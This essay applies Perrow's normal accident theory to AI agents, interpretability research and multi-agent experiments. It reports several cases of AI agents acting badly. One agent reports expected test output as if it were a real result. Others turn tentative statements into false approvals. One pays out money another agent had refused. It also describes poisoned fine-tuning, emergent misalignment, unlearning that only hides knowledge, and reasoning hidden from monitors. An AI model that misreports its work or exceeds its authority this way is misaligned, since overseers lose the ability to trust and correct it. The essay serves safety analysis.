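Another approach is to run AI agents many times and record what they do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general tasks, such as searching the web and handling files, and on 26 simulated customer service tasks for an airline. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

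Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of ability. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. To measure robustness to faults, the researchers made tools and connections fail with a probability of 20 percent and divided the resulting success rate by the normal one.

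Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when their instructions were rephrased. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

Some of these results bear on Perrow's two variables, coupling and complexity. An agent that can work around a failed tool has slack, so the good results on faults suggest looser coupling than critics might expect. But the order of an agent's actions changes between runs, which suggests complexity, because an engineer who has mapped one run can't assume the next will follow the same order.

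But the scores describe one agent at a time, and normal accidents arise from interactions between parts. The fault score is also an average over faults that occurred at random, so it doesn't show whether two faults together did more harm than each would have done alone. A test of Perrow's theory would need to show that. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because 99 harmless runs would hide one disastrous run. They suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before using an agent outside a trial, and they compare this with the certification that aviation systems need before use.

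### An illustration with six agents

A designer can use such numbers to compare ways of connecting a system. Suppose a company connects six agents and tools with 10 one-way links, each of which carries results from one to another. The cyclomatic complexity is 10 − 6 + 2 = 6. If the six formed a simple chain with five links, it would be 1.

The company then adds a shared memory that all six can read and write. This adds one point and 12 links, one in each direction for each of the six, so the complexity is now 22 − 7 + 2 = 17. The increase reflects a real change in how members of the group can affect each other. Previously there were 10 direct routes from one member to another, and now any of the six can affect any of the other five through the memory, which makes 30 routes. The memory is also a common-mode connection, because a single wrong entry can mislead all six. If all six can read the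 memory but only two can write to it, the complexity falls to 18 − 7 + 2 = 13.

The measure can also mislead. Suppose the company replaces the shared memory with a log that all six agents write to and none reads. The complexity rises from 6 to 16 − 7 + 2 = 11, although no agent can affect another through the log. Programmers have a rule of thumb that a program with a score above 10 may need a redesign, but there is no reason to think the same threshold suits groups of agents. The score is most useful for comparing two designs of the same system, but someone still has to check what the links do.

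A designer can measure coupling by dividing the time a fault takes to do serious harm by the time people need to notice and stop it. If the ratio is below 1, people will usually be too late. For comparison, operators at Three Mile Island took eight minutes to find the closed valves.

| Case | Time until harm | Time to notice and stop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island's steam generators | 2–3 minutes | 8 minutes | about 0.3 |
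| The same delay with other makers' steam generators | 15–30 minutes | 8 minutes | about 2–4 |
| Invented: agents act on a wrong memory entry at once | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.1 |
| Invented: the company holds the agents' actions overnight | 12 hours | 20 minutes | 36 |

The last two rows describe the same agents and the same fault. The company has changed only the time at which the agents' actions take effect, and it loses half a day as a result.

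The ratio is harder to estimate than it appears from the table. For agents, the time until harm would have to be measured in trials, such as planting a fault in a group of agents and watching it spread. The time people need depends on whether they understand what they see, as it did with the open relief valve at Three Mile Island. Complexity therefore lowers the ratio even if nothing in the system moves faster. Dulac and colleagues describe the reverse connection, in which tightly coupled designs lead to interactive complexity. Perrow drew complexity and coupling as separate axes, but a measurement of either will partly reflect the other.

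### Links that nobody drew

Graph measures count only known links, so they can miss the unplanned ones that most concerned Perrow. For example, a naval architect drawing a graph of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have had no reason to draw an arrow from the cargo to the engine room. Williams and Yampolskiy encountered a smaller case when they estimated the worst damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at a few hundred dollars. They then had to add a note that a similar robot had caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and that paramedics had to free her.

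In the shared-memory example, the seven points could have 42 one-way links between them, and the designer drew 22. Any of the other 20 might also exist without anyone knowing, for instance because two agents save temporary files in the same folder. Finding one would raise the score only from 17 to 18, even if that link caused the accident.

The score also depends on what the designer includes in the diagram. If all six agents and tools run on the same AI model, the designer could add that model as an eighth point with six outgoing links. The complexity would then be 28 − 8 + 2 = 22, even though the system itself had not changed. Silvast and Kelman make this point about the theory as a whole, arguing that whether an event is a normal accident depends on how one defines the system.

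A company could reduce both problems by saving its diagram before it deploys the agents, so that nobody can redraw the system afterwards to suit the theory. After each incident, investigators would check how many of the links involved were on the diagram. If most were, the incidents are probably component failures that somebody could have anticipated. If many were missing, the company has direct evidence of interactive complexity in Perrow's sense. The diagram would still show each agent as a single point and leave out everything that happens inside its model.

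## Whether a trained neural network is interactively complex

The AI model inside an agent is a neural network, a calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. If those numbers affect one another in ways nobody planned or can follow, the model may be the most complex part of the system.

### How training connects the parts

A language model turns a text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a probability for every word that could come next. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple rule to the total to get its activation. A strong activation usually means the text contains a particular pattern, such as a mention of Colorado. The neuron then adds its contribution to a shared channel, the residual stream, which all later layers take as input.

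The weights start out random, and a program adjusts them, not engineers. For each piece of training text, the program measures how wrong the model's prediction was and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of these steps the model predicts well, although nobody has decided which neuron should respond to what. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that the company's researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly but not why it leads to the behavior they see.

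### Three separate claims

Many theorists of AI accidents place AI on Perrow's chart based directly on this opacity. They combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that the network is opaque, so people cannot tell from its numbers why it does what it does. The second is that its parts interact in ways nobody planned. The third is that the larger system, which includes the software, equipment and people around the network, is interactively complex.

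An old computer program whose source code has been lost is opaque, although programmers planned every interaction in it. Conversely, *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a network with 32 weights that researchers at the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understand, even though its weights came from training and no one planned them. An opaque network can also be part of a simple system. If a post office uses one to read handwritten addresses, a misread address sends a letter to the wrong town, which everybody expects now and then. And a system can be interactively complex without containing a neural network, as Three Mile Island was.

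The three claims need separate evidence. Opacity depends on the observer, so better tools could reduce it. Unplanned interactions are a property of the network and exist whether or not anyone has found them. The third claim depends on what people connect the network to.

### How readable the neurons are

Until recently, most researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, thought that individual neurons were nearly useless for understanding a model. Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. When a rater scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability, the median score was 0 out of 14. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. For example, one neuron in an image model responded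 to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If that were typical, networks would resemble the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, where oil reached the engines because two compartments happened to be next to each other. An engineer who changed how a model handled cats might also change how it handled cars, and nobody could have predicted the connection.

Cammarata, who helped produce some of this evidence and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers had misread it. Ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer of that early image model from almost none to at least 99 percent. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have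 one main function. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Many neurons that looked like arbitrary mixtures had started with one concept and extended from it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still be involved in unrelated facts in different prompts. One neuron adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel, but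 its contribution is easy to read in each case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as economically with neurons as with the features that researchers extract by training a second network.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for caution in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which is that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the usual statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

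Testing whether a description predicts a neuron's behavior on new text is a better safeguard than judging whether it sounds plausible. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers concede that some neurons mix unrelated functions.

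If these findings hold, networks are less opaque than researchers believed in 2023. The findings also weaken the second claim somewhat, because when related concepts share a neuron, changing it will mostly affect related matters, where someone might think to look for side effects. But Perrow thought most interactions are linear even in systems prone to system accidents. His estimate of 90 percent was for interactions and Cammarata's is for neurons, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the accident at Three Mile Island happened even though everyone knew what each pump and valve was for.

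### From readable parts to a readable whole

The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word). Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the part of their model they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

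The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. There are about 98 million pairs among 14,000 neurons and about 41 billion among 286,000. In most pairs, the two neurons may have no important effect on each other. Even so, ruling out a surprise between any two neurons would require considering over 400 times as many pairs for the larger group, before looking at sets of three or more.

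People can also know every part of a small network without being able to explain fully how it works. Hilton describes a network of 16 neurons whose only task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. Its 432 weights would fit on a sheet of paper: 16 bring each number in, 256 connect the neurons to one another from one step to the next, and 160 lead to the ten possible answers. Researchers at the center put substantial effort into understanding this network but did not fully succeed.

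They try to work out how often the network is right by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. They count the network as fully understood only if the result leaves almost nothing about its accuracy surprising. This is a demanding standard, and engineers run chemical plants without understanding them so exactly. But it is relevant to accidents because sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1 percent chance of including a failure. Reasoning from the weights could in principle find the failure, and estimating such small probabilities is one of the uses Hilton has in mind.

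Interpretability teams at companies with much larger models have lowered their ambitions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact to support behavior. That would have been close to a direct test of whether a network is interactively complex. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey also cites urgency, so the changes are weaker evidence that networks are interactively complex. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now, and a team can drop a long project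 without concluding that it is impossible.

Lindsey's report does not contradict Cammarata's, because researchers could understand every neuron in a network and still miss how the neurons interact. Cammarata is optimistic that researchers can now study the connections between neurons, and they may succeed. For now, the evidence for order is much better for single neurons than for whole behaviors. It also comes from open models, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the same methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

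### Perrow's indicators inside a network

Perrow drew up his indicators of complexity for factories, ships and power plants, but most of them have some counterpart in a network.

| Perrow's indicator | Does it apply inside a trained network? |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Yes. Neurons in every layer add to the same shared channel |
| Common-mode connections | Yes. Unrelated facts can depend on the same neuron |
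| Interlocking subsystems | Probably, but it is unclear where one subsystem ends and the next begins |
| Controls that affect one another | Yes, during training, when one set of examples can change the effect of another |
| Unintended feedback loops | Mostly no. Within one step of a typical language model, signals run from input to output |
| Substitutes hard to find | Mostly no. A model usually still gets a fact right after changes to a few neurons |
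| Specialized staff | No. This concerns the people around the network |
| Indirect information | Partly. The readings are exact but their meaning is uncertain |
| Process only partly understood | Yes |

The shared channel has some order. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a researcher who has worked out what a neuron contributes can follow that contribution through much of the network.

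The entry on subsystems raises a problem for applying Perrow's framework to neural networks at all, because it is unclear what a network's subsystems are. Perrow could identify the pump room and the engine room as subsystems. Researchers often speak of "circuits" in a network, meaning groups of neurons that carry out a task together. But *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what the units of computation are. Without one, two people could divide the same network into different subsystems and disagree about whether those subsystems interlock.

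People monitoring a neural network have far better information in one respect than the operators at Three Mile Island had, because anyone with access to a model can read every activation exactly. But it is hard to interpret billions of readings in time to act, so companies also rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning is only an indirect indicator of what the model is doing, like the relief valve light at Three Mile Island. It may also be becoming less informative, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic has started to run monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its researchers do not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

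### When training has effects that nobody intended

The clearest evidence for unplanned interactions comes from fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to one task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. When the users in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared, although the code was just as flawed. The broad change in behavior therefore came from the combination of the code and its context.

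In hindsight the result makes some sense, because a model that learns to harm users in one way may pick up something more general about harming people, much as Cammarata's neurons spread into neighboring concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their original versions, neuron by neuron, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in earlier training. So a connection between bad code and bad advice may exist before fine-tuning begins, without the designers knowing about it.

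*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Perrow meant by interaction. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned only on "poisoned" examples, which carry an unwanted trait, gave misaligned answers about 7 percent of the time, much as it had before the training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples until only a fifth of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16 percent, though dilution would be expected to weaken any effect. The increase appeared only when the model received a particular kind of instruction, so a test without that instruction would have missed it. The researchers explain the result with a simple statistical model in which the clean examples supply a contrast that the poisoned data lacked.

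An inspector who tested each set of examples separately would have found one that did little and another that was clean. But Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built data sets, and developers can look for the effect now that someone has described it.

Training can also change a model less than its developers expect. Lindsey writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and found that most appear to hide it instead. A developer who sees the model fail a test on the subject could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

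These results support the second claim, that the parts of a network interact in ways nobody planned. They provide little evidence about tight coupling, because fine-tuning normally happens before a model is deployed, and a developer who finds a strange side effect can spend weeks studying it or discard the model.

### Whether the network is just one component

An engineer might reply that Perrow's theory does not apply inside a network, because the network is a single component, like an unreliable pump, and only the system around it can have a normal accident. Perrow's definitions partly support this view, because he counted an event as an accident only if it damaged at least a whole subsystem. A wrong answer does not damage the network. Its weights normally stay the same, and it can answer the next question correctly.

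Networks also tolerate the loss of many of their parts, so they seem to have a good deal of internal slack, in Perrow's terms. One dead neuron seldom matters, unlike the stuck valve at Three Mile Island. Tigges and colleagues could switch off most activations with little effect on average, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

This evidence is limited because Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest activations, which should matter least to the model's output, and left one part of the network untouched. When inneratom-ai included that part and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed about 12 percent of them, compared with 7.8 percent in the original test. The rise in error is also an average, which could hide a few passages where the model's predictions become far worse.

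More importantly, a network usually goes wrong because an unusual input activates its neurons in a combination that leads to a bad answer. The neurons are all still working, since they do not jam or wear out as valves do. Experiments that remove neurons do not test for this kind of failure. Extra neurons may not help, because those that represent related concepts are likely to respond to the same misleading input, so a single input could cause a common-mode failure.

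An engineer can usually treat something as a component if its failures are predictable from outside, even if it is complicated inside. An aircraft engine is intricate, but engineers know the main ways it fails and can plan for each. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set the limits of its behavior. But if a network can only approve a payment or refer it to a clerk, the designer sets those limits from outside. The network can then make only two kinds of mistake, and a bank can prepare for both without understanding how the network works. The objection therefore holds for uses like this, however complex the network is.

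The case against interactive complexity is much weaker for AI agents. An agent that chooses among 100 commands at each of ten steps can produce 10^20 different sequences, so no one can list the harmful ones in advance. The agent may also use one network to write a program, check it and report on the result. If fine-tuning has changed the network's behavior broadly, as in the experiments of Betley and colleagues, all three steps may go wrong together, even though the designer counted the check as a separate safeguard. The designer can restore some of the separation by limiting the commands or by having a person or an ordinary program do the check, but the network itself would be no simpler.

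## Experiments with groups of interacting AI agents

A company can connect several AI agents so that each does part of a job and passes its result on. The group's behavior then depends on how the agents affect one another as well as what happens inside each model. Researchers can have a group repeat the same job hundreds of times and record every message, which nobody can do with an accident at a power plant. In some experiments they only watch the group work, and in others they use fault injection, which means deliberately introducing an error, such as a lost message or a false statement, and following its effects. For Perrow's theory, it matters whether groups fail in ways that tests of each agent alone would miss, and whether a person watching could tell what was going wrong.

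### A discount that nobody approved

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated company workflows and ran them 1,158 times in all, using models from seven developers. In one workflow, six agents handle a customer's request for an 18 percent discount. One recorded run went like this:

1. In a meeting, a finance manager expressed a personal inclination to support the discount. Only the pricing committee could approve it, and nobody had asked the committee.
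2. The first agent summarized the meeting but left out that this was only one manager's inclination.
3. A second agent entered the request in the customer database. The status field offered four values, and none of them meant "one manager likes the idea". The agent recorded the request as reviewed, although nobody had submitted it for review.
4. Two later documents still mentioned that the discount needed approval.
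5. The last step combined the documents into an email, which told the customer that the discount was approved. The agent that sent it had noted earlier in the run that approval was missing.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. The first step is easy to find by testing one agent. In 94 percent of the summaries that Ma and colleagues assessed, the first agent dropped the manager's reservation. But an overconfident summary does little harm by itself, and it became a false promise only after other agents had built on it. In 50 runs, the database and a later summary disagreed. The agent that had to combine them chose the version closer to a firm commitment in 41 of those runs, and it did not point out the contradiction in any of the 50.

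Several failures therefore interacted, but the accident does not meet Perrow's second condition, that nobody could understand it at the time. Anyone who compared the meeting transcript with the email would have seen the problem, and in 89 percent of the runs some document stated outright that approval was missing or that nobody had requested it. The system also had slack, because the sales agent could hold the email back. Wrong information appeared in 96 of the 150 runs, and in 60 of those the group caught it before it reached the customer, usually at the sales agent. The setup did not reflect a serious effort at safety, because the researchers had built in the unsuitable status field on purpose. When they added four fields for details of the approval, 12 of 30 runs ended with a wrong email to the customer, compared with 9 of 30 before. That difference could be due to chance, but the extra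 fields did not visibly help.

### Failure rates in the simulated companies

The other four workflows also involve ordinary office work.

| Workflow | What counted as a failure | Failures | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five service agents compensate one customer | The total exceeds $40, although each payment is allowed | 47 of 60 | 78% (66–87%) |
| A powerful vice president blames a supplier for an outage | The official report gives a wrong cause | 45 of 120 | 38% (29–46%) |
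| Six agents handle a discount request | The email misstates whether anyone approved or requested it | 38 of 150 | 25% (19–33%) |
| An assistant asks a specialist agent for information | An employee receives restricted information | 70 of 90 | 78% (68–85%) |
| An agent chooses who reviews a contract | It passes over the only reviewer with access to company policy | 149 of 240 | 62% (56–68%) |

The intervals cover only chance variation between runs of these scenarios. They are not estimates of how often real companies would have such failures, because every contract run used the same contract and every outage run the same outage. The researchers also chose vulnerable settings. In the restricted-information workflow, for example, they told the specialist to trust its colleague and give complete answers, and no software filtered what it sent. The specialist could have asked what the employee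 was allowed to see, but it never did in the 90 runs.

A test of one agent would have revealed some of these weaknesses. The outage workflow is close to such a test, because the same model always played the person who blamed the supplier and only the agent that reviewed the claim varied. That agent blamed the supplier in 20 percent of runs when the claim came from the vice president and in 2 percent when it came from an intern. It reached the wrong conclusion in all 42 runs where it opened none of the records.

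The compensation failure required several agents, since no agent could pay the same customer twice. An employee handbook limited a customer's total compensation to $40, but no software enforced this. In one run, three payments had brought the total to $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the service recovery agent read the new total and paid $15 more. Each payment was within the agent's $20 limit. In about two-thirds of the runs that exceeded the $40 limit, the agent whose payment crossed it could see how much the customer had already received. Testing one agent with that payment history would probably have exposed the problem, but only if the tester had thought to supply it.

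The contract workflow gives the best evidence that the group caused the failure, because Ma and colleagues also had each reviewer examine the contract alone. Only the legal agent could look up the policy that one clause violated. It caught the clause 84 percent of the time when it received the contract, but it received the contract in only 38 percent of runs. The coordinating agent relied on each reviewer's own report of its ability and speed, and often chose a general analyst instead. When the researchers removed the time pressure from the coordinator's instructions, the share of contracts sent to the wrong reviewer fell from 77 to 20 percent. The agents and the links between them stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that slack prevents failures.

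Choosing a better model would not have solved all five problems. Llama 3.3 70B leaked restricted information in 1 of 9 runs, the best result of any model, but it sent 21 of 24 contracts to the wrong reviewer.

### Adding faults on purpose

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three existing agent groups. In MetaGPT, agents with different roles write software one after another. In Camel, one agent instructs another on a simulated shopping site. In Table-Critic, agents answer questions about tables, and a judge sends doubtful answers back for correction. The researchers ran 815 tasks with two models, GPT-5 and the weaker DeepSeek-V3, and repeated them with each fault that applied, which implies roughly 16,000 runs. They measured how many of its normally completed tasks each group still completed with the fault.

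| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Camel | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or misdirected messages | over 93% | not tested | not tested |
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | not tested | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 61–70% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | 0–14% | 2–13% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent without checking | 0% | 0% | 6–71% |

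MetaGPT handled repeated messages well because ordinary code filtered them out before they reached any model. Table-Critic usually recovered from a bad plan because its judge could send the work back, which gave the process slack. MetaGPT's process lacked this slack, so one bad plan could stop everything after it.

Vague instructions greatly harmed performance in all three groups, but they would also cause an agent working alone to fail. In one example, the researchers replaced "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". An agent could not recover the missing detail without asking the user, whether it worked alone or in a group.

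The order to trust another agent comes closest to what Perrow described, because in Table-Critic it involved two faults. The researchers told the judge to accept answers without checking them and also put errors into the reasoning behind those answers. The order disabled a check that might have caught the errors, much as the closed valves at Three Mile Island made the emergency pumps useless. With GPT-5, Table-Critic completed only 6 percent of its usual tasks. With DeepSeek-V3, it completed 71 percent, because the weaker model often disregarded the order.

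Even so, this interaction was not surprising. A judge ordered not to check answers will predictably miss errors, and a person reading the log could see the judge accept a faulty answer. Testing the judge alone would also have shown whether it obeyed such an order. Jia and colleagues did not inject the false reasoning into Table-Critic without the order, so the experiment does not show how much worse the two faults were together than separately.

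### How the pattern of connections affects the spread of errors

In the earlier example of six connected agents, a shared memory raised the complexity score. Jia and colleagues found a benefit of shared memory that the score doesn't measure. When they removed essential information from a message, Camel completed about 67 percent of its usual tasks and MetaGPT over 90 percent. MetaGPT's agents share a pool of earlier messages, so later agents could look up what was missing.

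A larger experiment supports the idea that a second route to information matters. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents, arranged in a chain, a hierarchy or a flat structure, more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks. They interfered with the messages between agents, for example by losing, delaying or corrupting them. With these faults, the flat groups still completed 53 percent of tasks, while the chains and hierarchies each completed about 3 percent.

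Nearly all of the flat groups' advantage came from the point where an agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. When this handoff was lost, the flat groups succeeded about 67 percentage points more often, because the deciding agent could get the evidence another way. At the two earlier points where the researchers interfered, the arrangement made almost no difference. In matched comparisons, switching to the flat arrangement turned 19 to 27 percent of failed runs into successes, while changing the model did so for less than 5 percent.

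These failures could not occur in one agent working alone, since they begin in the messages between agents. But the researchers injected only one fault per run, and its effects followed a path that the designers had specified. In Perrow's terms, most of these failures are component failures, and the experiment provides more evidence about coupling than about interactive complexity. The researchers also tested ways to recover lost evidence, which worked while one route was still sound but failed when the same fault reached every route, a common-mode failure.

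Among the failures with complete records, 21 percent produced no immediate sign of trouble, so a person watching would have had no warning. The figure was 76 percent when part of a message was missing, because the rest still read normally. A language model may carry on with incomplete input that a conventional program would often reject.

Other experiments make it hard to recommend one arrangement for everything. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) introduced mistakes into agents' answers in six systems and found that performance fell least in a hierarchy, by 5.5 percent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent in two other structures. In that hierarchy, one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, so the two may have corrected each other's mistakes. Whether a second agent can see and correct an error seems to matter more than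 whether the system is called a hierarchy. Adding an inspector, and letting agents challenge one another, corrected up to 96 percent of the errors.

Language models can also help a group of agents tolerate unreliable members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that, when some members were unreliable, groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of conventional software agents across several network layouts. Language models sometimes detect that a message makes no sense, which conventional programs usually do not.

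### Types of group failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) gives the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. Based on records from seven agent frameworks, it identifies 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor specification or design of the system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Only misalignment between agents clearly requires more than one agent. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) argues that it is also the hardest to fix. Rewriting an agent's instructions can clarify its role, but it does not help much when agents misjudge what information the others need.

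The futureagi blog post *why do multi agent llm systems fail* reports that this research found failure rates between 41 and 86.7 percent on standard tests. These are rates of unfinished or wrong tasks, some of which a single agent would also fail, so they are not accident rates.

The records are still useful because nobody built those groups to demonstrate a particular accident. Ma and colleagues gave 100 of the records to an AI auditor, which reported 29 problems. In one, an agent said it could not yet run a test and included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the software repair verified. As with the discount, one agent treated another's tentative statement as fact.

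*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, mainly warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection". It lists six ways that groups of agents within one organization can fail. Errors can cascade from agent to agent, and messages can lose information or go around in circles. Agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs. Agents can also conform to each other's mistakes, make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, or pursue individual goals that harm the group.

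It leaves out severity, because the harm depends on where an organization uses the agents. Laboratory experiments leave it out too. In the compensation run described above, the agents failed to add up separate decisions and overspent by $25 of imaginary money. The same failure could be serious if the agents were giving doses of a drug, but the experiment can't show whether a hospital would connect them that way or what other safeguards it would have.

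For the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, extended the analysis to agents from different organizations. They distinguish three settings:

- One organization controls all the agents and can change or stop any of them.
- Several organizations share an environment under agreed rules, but their incentives may conflict.
- Agents meet on public networks where no central authority governs them.

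Some failures in the later settings are closer to Perrow's idea. Problems may overwhelm human oversight before people can intervene, and messages between agents may drift until people can no longer read them. But in the experiments by Ma, Jia and Zhou and their colleagues, one operator controls every agent, as in the first setting, so they provide little evidence about the settings where incomprehensible failures seem most likely.

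Real use may also have more slack than an experiment. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that almost half of applications run fewer than five steps before a person evaluates the work. Someone who read the discount email before it was sent might well have asked to see the approval.

### Failures the researchers did not plan

Ma and colleagues also tried to repair their five workflows. In the compensation workflow, for instance, software now added up all earlier payments before allowing another one. They ran each repaired workflow 20 times with one model, and the original failure occurred in only 3 of the 100 runs, all in the discount workflow. With only 20 runs each, even a workflow with no observed failures could have a true failure rate of up to about 16 percent. Still, these were simple repairs to ordinary software, and the results support the engineers who argue that better design can prevent many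 such accidents.

The auditor then examined the repaired runs and reported 30 other problems. The researchers judged that 14 were further interaction risks, 14 were operational failures, and two had no proven effect. In the compensation workflow, the total now stayed within $40, but another agent, on its own authority, paid some customers money that the finance agent had already refused. This shows that a group of agents can pass its designers' test and still break a rule the test did not cover. It does not prove Perrow's claim that safeguards create new accidents, because agents may have been able to bypass a refusal before the repair.

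The auditor could explain these failures because it had the full record and the company's policies, and because the run was over. Perrow asks whether people can understand a failure while it is happening, and none of these experiments tested that by having a human operator monitor a running group. *Aegis* describes agent groups as hard to debug even after a run, partly because there are few examples in which someone has marked the faulty agent. Its researchers generated 9,533 such runs to help fill the gap.

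A more basic limit of fault injection is that researchers can inject only the faults they have thought of. An open-ended audit finds some that they haven't, but only among the agents, tools and rules they put into the simulation. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a method for testing agent groups automatically, states that no known work formally describes the range of things such a group might do. Without that description, nobody can calculate what share of the possible interactions a test has covered, even after 29,000 runs.

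## Dependence on a few models as a source of simultaneous failure

An agent that checks another agent's work adds little protection if both run on the same model. Likewise, if thousands of organizations rely on one model, a fault in it can affect all of them on the same day.

### What extra checkers are worth

If three checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, independently of one another, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Three copies that miss the same errors still miss 10 percent, because the second and third catch nothing that the first missed.

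Most real groups of checkers fall somewhere in between. A simple way to describe them is to assume that a share s of errors fools every checker, and that each checker misses any other error independently with probability q. Then n checkers together miss s + (1 − s)qⁿ of all errors. In this table, q is set so that a single checker always misses 10 percent:

| Errors that fool every checker | One checker misses | Three miss | Ten miss |
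|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If just 1 percent of errors fool every checker, three checkers together miss about eleven times as many errors as three independent checkers would, and adding seven more hardly helps. A company that tested each checker separately would measure a 10 percent miss rate in every row of the table, so it could not tell which row described its checkers.

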